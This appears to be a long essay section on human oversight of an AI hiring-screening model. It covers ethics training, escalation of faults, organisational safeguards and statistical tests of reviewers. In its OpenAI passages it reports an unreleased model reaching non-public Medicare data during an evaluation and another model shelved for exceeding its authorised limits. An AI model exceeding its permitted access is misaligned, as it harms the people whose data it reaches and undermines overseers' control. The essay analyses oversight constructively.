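
Organisations often give staff a code of ethics, which is even cheaper than a checklist. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations, such as whether to take company data home on a personal hard drive to continue working. About half learned that their fictional employer followed the code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

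The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the situations. But McNamara and colleagues tested only a single reading of a document, so their result does not show that training fails. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. Many participants may already have agreed with the code, and none faced real consequences for their choices.

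One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers had programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Nineteen of the students later mentioned the scandal, and none of them had been willing to write software that cheats a test. Students who did not mention it were significantly more likely to be willing to do so. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real stories may influence developers more than a code of ethics does, but students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. The employer could still try this at little expense by telling new recruiters about the payroll applicant and the mistake that nearly kept her from getting an interview.

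*Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* (Qi, 2026) tested a whole course by randomly assigning 16 classes at three Chinese universities to either four 90-minute sessions on AI ethics or their usual lessons. The sessions covered principles and rules, small-group discussion of dilemmas, giving credit for AI's help, and privacy. The 240 students in the analysis answered questions about six dilemmas before the course, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Two raters who did not know which students had taken the course scored the answers from 1 to 5.

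Students who took the course improved 0.35 points more than the others, or about a third of one level on the scale. Four weeks later, the difference was 0.22 points. The benefit was larger among students who used AI more often, perhaps because they had more chances to apply what they had learned. These results are better evidence than the pilots provide, because Qi had a comparison group and scored what students wrote rather than how much they enjoyed the sessions.

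The trial still has weaknesses. The researcher designed the course and had not registered the study in advance. All three tests used the same six dilemmas, but both groups took them, so familiarity alone cannot explain the gap. A bigger concern is that the first session taught the principles common to AI ethics guidelines, and the raters' scoring guide came from those same principles. Some students may simply have learned which words earn marks. The trial measured only what students said they would do, and it cannot show which part of the course helped.

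Other teaching has had mixed results. *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity* covers 21 studies of nursing students in Asia and the Middle East, and separates lectures from teaching in which students take part. In one study, a seven-week programme of lectures, group discussions and films left students' overall moral sensitivity unchanged. Adding discussion to an employer's course may therefore not be enough to make it work.

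### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods, using the invented employer's figures for staff time.

| Method | Staff time | Best use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral exercise | 27 hours for nine people | A new system or policy where people may not agree which values are at stake | Three small pilots without comparison groups |
| Moral case deliberation | 6 hours for six people | One real case that troubles the people handling it | Many favourable self-reports, but weak or no effects in controlled studies |
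| Ethicist in the team | 32 hours a month | Design choices that come up every week | Haan and colleagues' review does not cover expert advice |
| Checklist or impact assessment | 2 hours for a checklist, more for an assessment | Known problems that people might forget | A health-care toolkit raised awareness but did not reduce distress |
| Ethics course | 6 hours per person | Staff who do not yet recognise common moral problems | Qi's trial found a modest gain in written answers |

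The employer does not need all five. It could start with a short checklist, because it already knows that the software drops unpaid work and that the model misreads parental leave. An hour's deliberation each month would let recruiters practise on a case they found hard. The employer could save the three-hour exercise for policy questions, such as whether unpaid work should count for every post. It should just ask people about simple matters, such as which day to hold the meeting.

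The right remedy also depends on why recruiters are making poor decisions. If they don't notice that a gap in a CV might be a career break, a course or regular discussion of cases may help. If they notice but disagree about what fairness requires, they need a chance to hear each other's reasons and someone with the authority to decide. But if they know that a rejection is wrong and approve it anyway to protect a speed bonus, the employer should change the bonus.

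## Getting the organisation to act on what overseers find

A recruiter at the invented employer can override wrongful rejections, but she cannot change the model that keeps producing them. Suppose she reads 90 rejected applications from people with career breaks and finds 12 in which the model listed parental leave as a dismissal. Six of those 12 applicants are suited to the job, so she puts them forward. The retrained model rejects 248 people with career breaks each month. If her files are typical, about 17 of the 248 are suitable applicants whose leave it misread, and a colleague who only skims the covering letters will let those rejections through.

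She therefore has to report the pattern to someone who can change the system. The table shows one way to organise this, with invented deadlines.

| Step | Who decides | By when | How the concern gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The recruiter | The same day | She corrects each file and tells nobody about the pattern |
| Triage | The analyst | Two working days | The monthly totals look normal |
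| Decision | The compliance officer, who has no hiring targets | Five working days | It waits for a meeting or for the provider's next release |
| Correction | The head of recruitment, who instructs the provider | Four weeks | The employer takes the provider's word that the fault has gone |
| Answer to the recruiter | The compliance officer | The day of the decision | She hears nothing and stops reporting |
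| Notice to people harmed | The compliance officer | Two weeks after the decision | The employer helps only future applicants |

### From a report to a corrected model

The recruiter should list the 12 files in her report, quote the sentences about leave and note what she doesn't know, such as whether the model also misreads sick leave. She should not have to prove the cause. The software can alert the analyst whenever recruiters give the same reason for five overrides in a month. Otherwise, three recruiters might each see four cases, and none would think it was a pattern.

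At triage, the employer's own criterion could mislead the analyst. The model shortlists suited people with and without career breaks at the same rate, so neither of her limits requires her to act. But the rates are equal because the model also passes over suited people without career breaks, for other reasons, and that doesn't justify rejecting someone for a dismissal that never happened.

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, says that deployers will have to define acceptable operating ranges for fairness measures and reassess them with experience. The analyst can use such a range to decide when the totals require action, but the totals can stay within it despite a serious fault. For triage, she should therefore also check whether the report describes a factual error that will probably happen again. If it does, she should pass it on and hold the rejections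 of people with career breaks until a recruiter has compared each summary with the letter. At two minutes each, 248 comparisons would take about eight hours a month.

The compliance officer can then keep the hold, take these applications away from the model, or stop the screening. If she misses her deadline, the hold should continue, because otherwise anyone who would prefer to do nothing could get their way by delaying.

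When the provider says it has fixed the fault, the recruiter who found it should test the new version. She can run the original 12 files again, along with some that say "maternity" or "adoption leave", in case the fix covers only one phrase. A compliance officer who decides against a change should tell the recruiter why and name someone more senior who can reconsider.

The people already rejected are the easiest to forget. If the model has misread leave for six months, it has recommended rejecting about 100 suitable applicants as a result, although recruiters will have overruled some of those recommendations. The employer can reconsider those who applied for posts that are still vacant, and it can tell the others what happened and invite them to apply again. Some may complain or sue, which gives the employer a motive to stay quiet, so the head of recruitment should not decide alone whether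 to tell them.

### Who carries the risk of objecting

This process depends on the recruiter reporting what she sees and on somebody wanting to hear it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their colleagues were usually friendly but often did not act on their advice.

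Launch dates were one reason. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set deadlines to satisfy investors. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changing it would delay the launch. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" if that meant getting in the way of a product.

Targets made this worse, because companies judged teams on revenue or monthly users, and staff who wanted to slow something down had to prove that going ahead would lose money. One intern's job was to find such proof, and he never saw any that was strong enough. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on personal contacts, which they could lose in any reorganisation.

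The risk therefore fell on individuals. One man who had started his company's work on AI ethics left because he expected to be the one who would have to blow the whistle on a bad product, and "there were really no protections in place for me". Interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups were more likely to feel they had to speak up, and more likely to suffer for it.

These accounts come from 25 people, though Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or those with the worst experiences may have been unable to talk. But the wider literature supports their main point. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies often gave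 responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and several described leaders pushing back when it would cost money or delay a launch.

Deng and colleagues also found progress, with recent studies describing mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards that were rare a few years earlier. But practitioners worry that without enough time and staff, these measures become box-ticking. Most of the research concerns people who build AI systems, and 130 of the 161 studies included participants from the United States, so the findings may apply less well to recruiters at a European employer.

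In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, 123 respondents said their software had ethical issues. Only 61% of them felt that others valued their opinions on these issues, and about a quarter felt they could rarely or never intervene. Yet only 19% rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues. This is rough evidence, but it seems that most people who see a problem do tell someone above them, and that much of the difficulty comes afterwards. If so, telling recruiters to speak up will help less than giving the people they speak to a deadline for responding.

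### Changing what people gain and lose

One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed was advised that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's main targets. But staff can spend their time looking for a measure of fairness instead of fixing problems. The invented employer has an easier task because it can count the confirmed errors still uncorrected after four weeks and make this number part of the head of recruitment's appraisal. It should not pay recruiters for each concern they raise, since that would reward trivial reports.

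The employer should also protect recruiters who object. A recruiter needs a way to report faults without going through her manager, and time spent on a report should not count against her file quota. If the compliance officer overrules her, the record should name the officer and give the reasons. She then no longer risks becoming a moral crumple zone for a fault she reported.

Deng and colleagues list several arguments that practitioners have used to win leaders' support, including the company's reputation, customer demand and the risk of breaking the law. Appeals to profit can work, but several studies in the review warn that companies persuaded this way tend to fix what the public can see. That would serve the 17 applicants a month badly, because none of them knows why the employer rejected them. Legal duties are more dependable for problems the public can't see. In *Walking the Walk of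 AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on their interviews, Ali and colleagues argue that regulation could give leaders a reason to act and protect staff who raise problems. Some of their interviewees feared that uniform rules could backfire, for example by making every platform collect demographic data about its users.

### Herrmann's organisation in the loop

Three researchers have proposed ways to build an organisation around its overseers. Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, argues that keeping a person in the loop will fail unless managers do their part. He developed the idea with a colleague from research on predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when machines will need repair. He describes seven things that managers have to look after:

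- **Coordination.** Managers set rules for who may intervene, how and when, so that others know whether an intervention is still in force.
- **Preparation.** Personnel staff and team leaders train people to reject or adjust the AI's results, encourage them to do it and protect them when they do.
- **Other people affected.** Anyone whose work or interests an intervention touches should hear about it.
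- **Changing conditions.** New laws, markets, technology or ethical debates may call for different interventions.
- **Quality assurance.** Somebody checks whether interventions were reasonable and whether the people making them had the skill.
- **Evolution of the AI.** Corrections to single outputs lead, where necessary, to changes in the system, and overseers learn how those changes affect their own work.
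- **The original task.** Managers adapt the work itself to make oversight easier, for example by having people decide before they see the AI's proposal.

Herrmann's most useful point for the employer, on quality assurance, is that managers should notice when people keep making the same intervention, and consider reconfiguring the system so that they no longer need to. By this standard, a recruiter having to correct the same mistake for six parents suggests a management failure, however well she does it. His example of deciding first is less certain, since it did not help in the heart-sound trial. He also acknowledges that people may not want to oversee AI at all, and that researchers still need to find out what motivates them.

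### Banks's relationships around the loop

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people. She draws on research suggesting that expertise comes from working with others and is not simply an individual's knowledge. If that is right, a recruiter's ability to judge the model's output will depend partly on whom she talks to.

Banks names three relationships. The first is between the professionals who use a system. She expects AI to weaken it, because a score that seems certain gives people less reason to ask a colleague. The second is between users and developers, who each know things the other needs. At the employer, recruiters know how parents describe their leave and the provider's engineers know how the software extracts dates, so together they could probably find the fault in an hour. The third is between users and the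 people their decisions affect, such as the applicant who could have told the recruiter that she had never been dismissed.

She gives only indirect evidence that professional contact is weakening. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that flattered them. This finding may not apply to a screening model that only outputs a score, such as 34, because a score doesn't flatter the user. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an earlier article about courts, Banks (2026) concludes that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task for the judges who use them, which supports her broader claim that oversight needs more people.

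### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux warns that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. To guard against this, he borrows from democratic theory the idea that citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers are all designed on the assumption that officials might abuse their position. He derives six principles for human oversight, which the employer could apply as follows.

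| Laux's principle | What the employer could do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Explain in writing why it uses the model, with evidence that recruiters catch its errors |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditor every few years, so that no auditor has to please it to keep the contract |
| Collective decisions | Have three people decide whether to lift a hold |
| Limited competence of institutions | Let the analyst hold a batch but not rewrite the criterion she applies |
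| Justiciability and accountability | Give rejected applicants an appeal, and accept that a court may review the result |
| Transparency | Publish who checks the model, how they do it and how often they miss errors |

The table specifies three people because Laux thinks two are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements. He also points out that the principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who leaves after two years is harder to capture, but takes her knowledge of the model with her. Laux wrote mainly about public bodies. He expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence.

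### Where the three accounts meet and conflict

Herrmann, Banks and Laux all argue that oversight takes more than a capable person with a well-designed screen. Herrmann describes how repeated overrides can lead to changes in the system, and Banks explains where overseers get the knowledge to recognise a problem. Laux asks what happens if the people in charge would rather not know. Herrmann relies on team leaders to protect staff who intervene, but a team leader with her own speed target is poorly placed to do so, whereas an appeal or an outside auditor doesn't depend on her goodwill.

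Banks wants users and developers to work closely together, while Laux worries about reviewers who become too close to the companies they review. The employer can follow both by applying Banks's advice to recruiters, who should talk to the provider's engineers every week, and Laux's to the auditor, who should not. None of the three has measured whether organisations that follow these principles cause less harm.

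### OpenAI and the Australian government

Organisations can be slow to report a concern to outsiders, as OpenAI was after a serious incident in 2026. During an evaluation on 18 June, one of its unreleased models gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company says the model did not access personal health records or other sensitive data.

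Going by the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had logged the incident internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. It then took 29 days to send the email, which took nine more to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI found the breach only while reviewing past training incidents, so better monitoring would have shortened the first period. But it could not have shortened the other two, when people already had the information and it had not reached those who needed it.

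OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. This is a failure of triage, because deciding whether a government should know about a breach goes beyond the technical question of how a system got in and needs someone with wider authority.

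Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened. It had also begun to monitor training in real time, and had told the state government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. This is weak evidence that the new routine will last, because it is only one faster report, described by the company while it was under public pressure. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, which would make the timing of reports depend less on the company's judgement.

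The invented employer can copy the main lesson by deciding in advance whom it will tell, who will tell them and how. It should be more careful about telling people early, because an applicant can do very little with a warning that a model may have misread her file, whereas a government that receives a false alarm can check its own records. The employer could first reopen the applications that mention leave, which might take a few days, and then write to the people it had actually wronged.

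### The power to stop a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). People with the power to stop the release acted on a test result before customers could use the model. Many of the staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues had been unable to get this outcome.

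It is still only one decision, and OpenAI made it while governments and the press were watching the company closely. The same leaders could have released the model, and they can change their minds. An employer that stops its screening model is in a similar position, because a head of recruitment with 30 vacancies to fill will soon ask to switch it back on. The decision to stop should therefore state the conditions for restarting the system. For the misread leave, the condition could be that the system processes 100 test files in a row without the error, checked by someone outside the recruitment team.

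Outsiders could make such decisions harder to reverse quietly. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. By early October the pledges were less than four weeks old, too recent to judge by results.

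Their value will depend on details that Laux's principles help identify. An evaluator whom the company pays and can dismiss has a reason to avoid criticising it. One who sees only finished test reports may never meet the engineer who had doubts about the test. An evaluator who can advise but not publish leaves the decision with the company. The same applies to the employer's auditor, who should be able to speak to recruiters without a manager present and to report an ignored warning to someone outside the company.

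## Testing whether oversight works

If an outside auditor asks the invented employer for proof that its recruiters catch the model's mistakes, she will probably receive a record of who approved each rejection and a figure for how often recruiters overrode the model. Neither shows whether the checking reduces errors.

### Signatures and override rates

A signature doesn't show whether the reviewer read the file. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer seems to be in control but can't in practice judge independently. It recommends examining past cases to see how good the overrides were and whether reviewers could have changed the outcome.

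An override rate is only slightly more informative. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that a rate consistently below 5% may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but notes that the AI could also be very accurate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing it. Given enough files, this comparison can expose a recruiter who approves everything, but matching rates don't show that she is overriding the right files.

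The retrained model described earlier makes 200 errors in 1,000 applications, passing over 84 suited people and shortlisting 116 unsuited ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a recruiter reviews all 1,000. She corrects 120 of the 200 errors and wrongly changes 80 of the 800 correct decisions. Her override rate is therefore 20%, the same as the model's error rate, but 40% of her overrides are wrong. She leaves 80 errors in place and adds 80 new ones, so the total falls only from 200 to 160.

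A recruiter who overrode 200 files at random would have the same override rate, but she would correct about 40 errors and add 160, leaving 320 errors in total.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people distinguish a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight by treating an AI system's error as the signal. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. Each of the recruiter's decisions then has one of four results:

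| | Model wrong (200) | Model right (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter overrides | 120 hits | 80 false alarms |
| Recruiter accepts | 80 misses | 720 correct acceptances |

Her hit rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%, and her false alarm rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%. These rates depend on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell faulty decisions from sound ones, and on her readiness to intervene when she sees possible evidence of an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because she sees the difference better or because she has become more suspicious. An accuracy score alone cannot show which has happened.

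The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For this recruiter, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. The formula assumes that the evidence she sees follows normal curves of equal width for faulty and sound files. Under that assumption, two colleagues with the same sensitivity but a different readiness to intervene would get these results:

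| Recruiter | Errors corrected | Sound decisions changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 80 of 200 (40%) | 30 of 800 (4%) | 150 |
| The original recruiter | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 |
| Eager | 160 of 200 (80%) | 195 of 800 (24%) | 235 |

The eager recruiter catches the most errors, but her final decisions contain more errors than the model would have made alone. Telling everyone to be more critical would push the whole team towards her results. Showing recruiters the covering letters could instead raise their sensitivity, so that they catch more errors without changing more sound decisions. How ready they should be to intervene depends partly on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is, as the formulas in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) show.

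Langer and colleagues stress that the employer also has to choose a standard of fairness in order to count hits and misses for unfairness. The retrained model has equal error rates for the two groups but unequal selection rates. If the analyst lets the batch through, she is right if the standard is equal error rates, but she has missed an error if it is equal selection rates. The employer must therefore choose the standard before it tests her, because otherwise it could pick whichever one makes the results look better.

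### When review adds more errors than it removes

Now suppose the provider improves the model so that it errs in only 50 of 1,000 cases, while the original recruiter's rates stay the same. She corrects 30 of the 50 errors but wrongly changes 95 of the 950 sound decisions, so her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 115. She is as skilled as before, but she now has fewer errors to correct and more sound decisions that she might wrongly change.

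The point at which her review stops helping follows from the two rates. Let *e* be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong. Review removes a share *eH* and adds a share (1 − *e*)*F*, so it reduces the total only if:

*eH* > (1 − *e*)*F*, which is the same as *e* > *F*/(*H* + *F*)

With a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the break-even error rate is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The recruiter would be useful when the model errs in 20% of cases and harmful when it errs in 5%. In practice, her rates would probably change as the model improved. She might notice the improvement and intervene less, or pay less attention and miss more errors.

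This calculation treats every error as equally bad. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a wrong override, review does more good than harm when *k* × *eH* is greater than (1 − *e*)*F*. At 50 errors, the recruiter prevents 30 and causes 95, so *k* must be more than 95/30, or about 3.2. Many people would accept that rejecting a suitable applicant is more than 3.2 times as bad as holding an unnecessary one-hour interview.

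But a wrong override can also reject a suited applicant. In the earlier example, the model makes 200 errors. If the recruiter's rates are the same for everyone, she shortlists about 50 of the 84 suited people among the 548 the model would reject, along with 46 unsuited ones. Among the 452 it would shortlist, she rejects about 70 unsuited people but also 34 suited ones. The number of suited people rejected therefore falls only from 84 to about 67.

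If recruiters could add people to the shortlist but not remove them, the number would fall to 34. The employer would then spend about 70 more hours interviewing unsuited people, or roughly two hours for each suited person it kept. This seems worthwhile, because the employer has already decided that passing over suited people is the model's most serious harm.

### Measuring the rates

Laux wrote in 2023 that there was no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are, so the employer has to measure how reliable its own are. It could start by auditing real decisions. Someone who has seen neither the model's score nor the recruiter's verdict would judge 100 of the 800 she accepted and 100 of the 200 she overrode. In the example, about ten of the first 100 and 40 of the second would be wrong, which scales up to 80 misses and 80 false alarms. At five minutes a file, the audit would take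 17 hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing a sample of agreements, because auditing only overrides would never reveal rubber-stamping.

An audit is less useful when errors are rare, because a sample may contain none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for how many audited cases without an error are needed to claim that a task needs no review. If skipping review is acceptable when the error rate is below *q*, the claim needs roughly 3/*q* such cases, so an employer with a limit of 2% would need 150. This is because, at an error rate of *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is about *e*<sup>−*qn*</sup> (where *e* is about 2.718), which falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3.

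The employer could also plant known errors in the recruiters' files. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies whose AI agents carry out AI research and where AI monitors already do most of the checking. The test would measure how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The paper also proposes timing three stages: from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. The employer could plant the same misreading in several recruiters' files to see whether anyone reports the pattern and how long the analyst takes to respond.

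Planted errors have to be realistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors. The first errors were too easy to spot, and some good ones required deleting text as well as adding mistakes. The employer could adapt errors its recruiters have already seen, such as parental leave listed as a dismissal or a summary that leaves out voluntary payroll work. It also needs correct files that look suspicious, because planted errors measure detections but not false alarms.

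*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that even realistic planted errors test only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They can also make recruiters look better at catching errors than they are. *Counting the Bandages* cites research on the "low-prevalence effect", the tendency of people to miss more targets when targets are rare. If the improved model makes 50 errors a month and the employer plants another 50 in one month, the number of errors doubles and recruiters may catch a larger share than usual. Spreading the 50 over six months would add only about eight a month.

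The results will still be imprecise. If recruiters catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate is roughly 46% to 74%. If they catch 120 of 200, it narrows to about 53% to 67%. Imprecision about false alarms matters even more. If recruiters wrongly change five of 50 sound files, their true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. With a hit rate of 60%, the break-even error rate could then be anywhere from 6% to 26%, so the employer couldn't be confident that review helps even when the model errs in 20% of cases. The employer should therefore include more sound files than planted errors, perhaps 200.

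### Protecting applicants and staff during tests

A planted error must not harm a real applicant. The employer shouldn't put a false summary on a live application, since a recruiter who missed it would reject someone for a mistake the employer made on purpose. The employer can invent applicants, or use old files with identifying details removed if the law allows this. The software should stop the recruiter's decision on a test file from triggering a letter or filling an interview slot, and the analyst should leave test files out of her totals.

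The test should also be fair to recruiters. A signed consent form is weak protection because an employee may not feel free to refuse. The employer should first agree with staff, or their representatives, what the test is for, who will see individual results and when it will delete them. It should then tell recruiters that planted files will appear during the year, but not which ones.

ThinkTech says that people who know about a test may behave differently and that blind checks are more reliable. A general warning to recruiters that they will be tested makes the test less realistic, but recruiters who discover a secret test may stop admitting mistakes that the employer needs to hear about. If the warning makes recruiters more careful all year, applicants benefit, although the measured hit rate will then hold only while testing continues.

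A small test can make a recruiter look incompetent through bad luck, which matters because managers may want to use the results to discipline individuals. Suppose ten recruiters each receive five of the 50 planted errors, and each has a true hit rate of 60%. There is about a 60% chance that at least one of them will catch no more than one error. The employer should use small tests to judge the process, including the time it gives people, and offer anyone with a poor result more practice before drawing conclusions about her. If a recruiter keeps missing obvious errors over hundreds of files, with enough time to read them, the employer owes it to applicants to move her to other work.

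### Taking over and doing better together

Hit and false alarm rates measure error detection, the middle of the three levels of effectiveness that Gaube and colleagues describe. They don't measure whether people can take over when the system fails. To test this, the employer could switch the model off for two days. About 100 applications would arrive in that time, and recruiters would need a little over eight hours to read them. The employer would check whether everyone knew who was in charge, whether the recruiters finished on time and whether their decisions were as accurate as before. A team could pass this test easily and still be poor at spotting errors, because recruiters would know that the model was off, whereas they have to notice a wrong score themselves.

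Testing for synergy, the highest level, requires comparing the recruiters alone, the model alone and both together on randomly assigned files. In the first example, the pair makes 160 errors and the model alone makes 200. If the recruiter alone would make 150, the pair is better than the model but worse than she is. She reads all 1,000 files either way, so the employer would have little reason to keep the model. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. An employer therefore shouldn't assume synergy without testing for it, although oversight can reduce errors without achieving synergy.

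Oversight that does well in these tests may still demand too much of the overseers or the organisation. Langer and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl working group on evaluation wanted to measure overseers' cognitive load and motivation, as well as the cost to the organisation. The group also recommended combining numbers with qualitative evidence, which matters most for the moral part of the work.

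### Assessing moral judgement without an answer key

The employer can check a date against a CV, but it can't look up in any document whether an applicant's three years as a carer should count against her. It can still look for signs of good and bad judgement.

A test of oversight could start with the recruiters' reasons. Two readers who don't know the recruiter or the outcome could mark 40 written decisions, checking whether each one names a checkable fact, applies the right criterion, considers the harm to those affected and would support the same decision for a similar applicant. If the readers often disagree, the marking scheme needs work before anyone relies on it. This method favours people who write well, since a recruiter who saw the right answer at once may record it badly. It also can't detect a false reason.

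In a consistency test, different recruiters see two versions of an application that differ only in something that should not matter, such as whether a man or a woman took the career break. If, over many pairs, recruiters count the break against women more often than against men, something is wrong even if every written reason looks respectable. Other pairs should differ in something that does matter, such as recent payroll experience, because a recruiter who rejects everyone would pass the first test. A team could still pass both kinds of test while applying an unfair rule to everyone.

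A panel could find such a rule. Five people, including an employment lawyer and someone who has taken a long career break, might judge 30 difficult files separately before discussing them. If all five agree, a recruiter who decided otherwise should have to explain why. If they split three to two, the test should be whether the recruiter saw that the case was difficult and escalated it, not whether the recruiter agreed with the majority. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with scientific papers, where reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect. The panel may also share a blind spot, and its members have more time and less pressure than a recruiter with a post to fill.

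Appeals bring in people whom the employer did not choose. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by the number of cases, because people may not know how to object or may fear that it will count against them. It recommends also checking:

- whether people can find and use the procedure
- how long it takes
- how often it leads to a correction
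- whether the same problem comes back
- whether someone other than the original decision-maker looks at the case again

Suppose four of 500 rejected applicants appeal and three succeed. The employer cannot conclude that three-quarters of its rejections are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

To hear from people who don't appeal, the employer could ask a random sample of successful and unsuccessful applicants whether they understood the decision and had a chance to explain their circumstances. In a talk included in the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University argued that formal audits often miss harms the public experiences, especially in marginalised communities, and that users have uncovered some of these harms themselves. But applicants see only their own case, so they can feel respected by a polite process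 that treated them unfairly, or aggrieved by a fair decision. People who have lost trust in the employer may not reply.

These methods are most convincing when they point to the same problem. If a panel thinks the four-week training limit is too strict, and rejected carers independently say they could have relearned the work in six weeks, the employer has good reason to reconsider the limit, even though every recruiter applied it correctly.

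### Testing for legal compliance

An organisation also has to show regulators that its oversight complies with the law. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe a range of tests for Article 14 of the AI Act, from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while testers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

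Checklists are cheap, but an employer can tick every box while its recruiters miss most errors. The list could also grow without end, because the law doesn't specify details such as how long an overseer may work without a break. Experiments provide better evidence, but they need people trained in research methods, and their results may not apply to another workplace. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat them after each software update or change of staff. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, the later published version, also lists deciding when to update the tests among the main difficulties.

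Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This would miss cases where an employer's checklist gives a clear but wrong result. It would be safer to require some testing with real overseers wherever a missed error could do serious harm, whatever the checklist result. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, goes further and calls for every high-risk use to be tested for whether people follow good advice and correct bad advice.

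An employer can prepare a basic test in about 29 hours if it spends 15 minutes on each of 50 planted errors and five minutes confirming that each of 200 other files is sound. A small firm might manage that once a year. A controlled comparison of several screen designs would be much harder for a small firm to run and is better suited to the provider or to researchers.

Other attempts to turn the Act into checks show the same divide. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to methods of verification. One check is to confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time, which an auditor can do in minutes. Another is to assess whether people can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which requires the auditor to watch them do it.

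Technical standards were supposed to clarify these expectations. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were developing a Trustworthiness Framework, and the international bodies ISO and IEC had a draft, 42105, that also covered oversight. The EU's standards for the Act were still not ready in July 2026. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, small businesses cannot be sure what the law requires, and almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. An organisation could even justify its existing process after the fact as the best one possible.

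The employer can make that harder by writing down its pass mark before it tests anyone. It might require recruiters to catch at least half of the planted errors and wrongly change no more than 10% of the correct files. It should also record the model's error rate when it runs the test, because if the model improves, the same recruiters could pass again next year and still do more harm than good.
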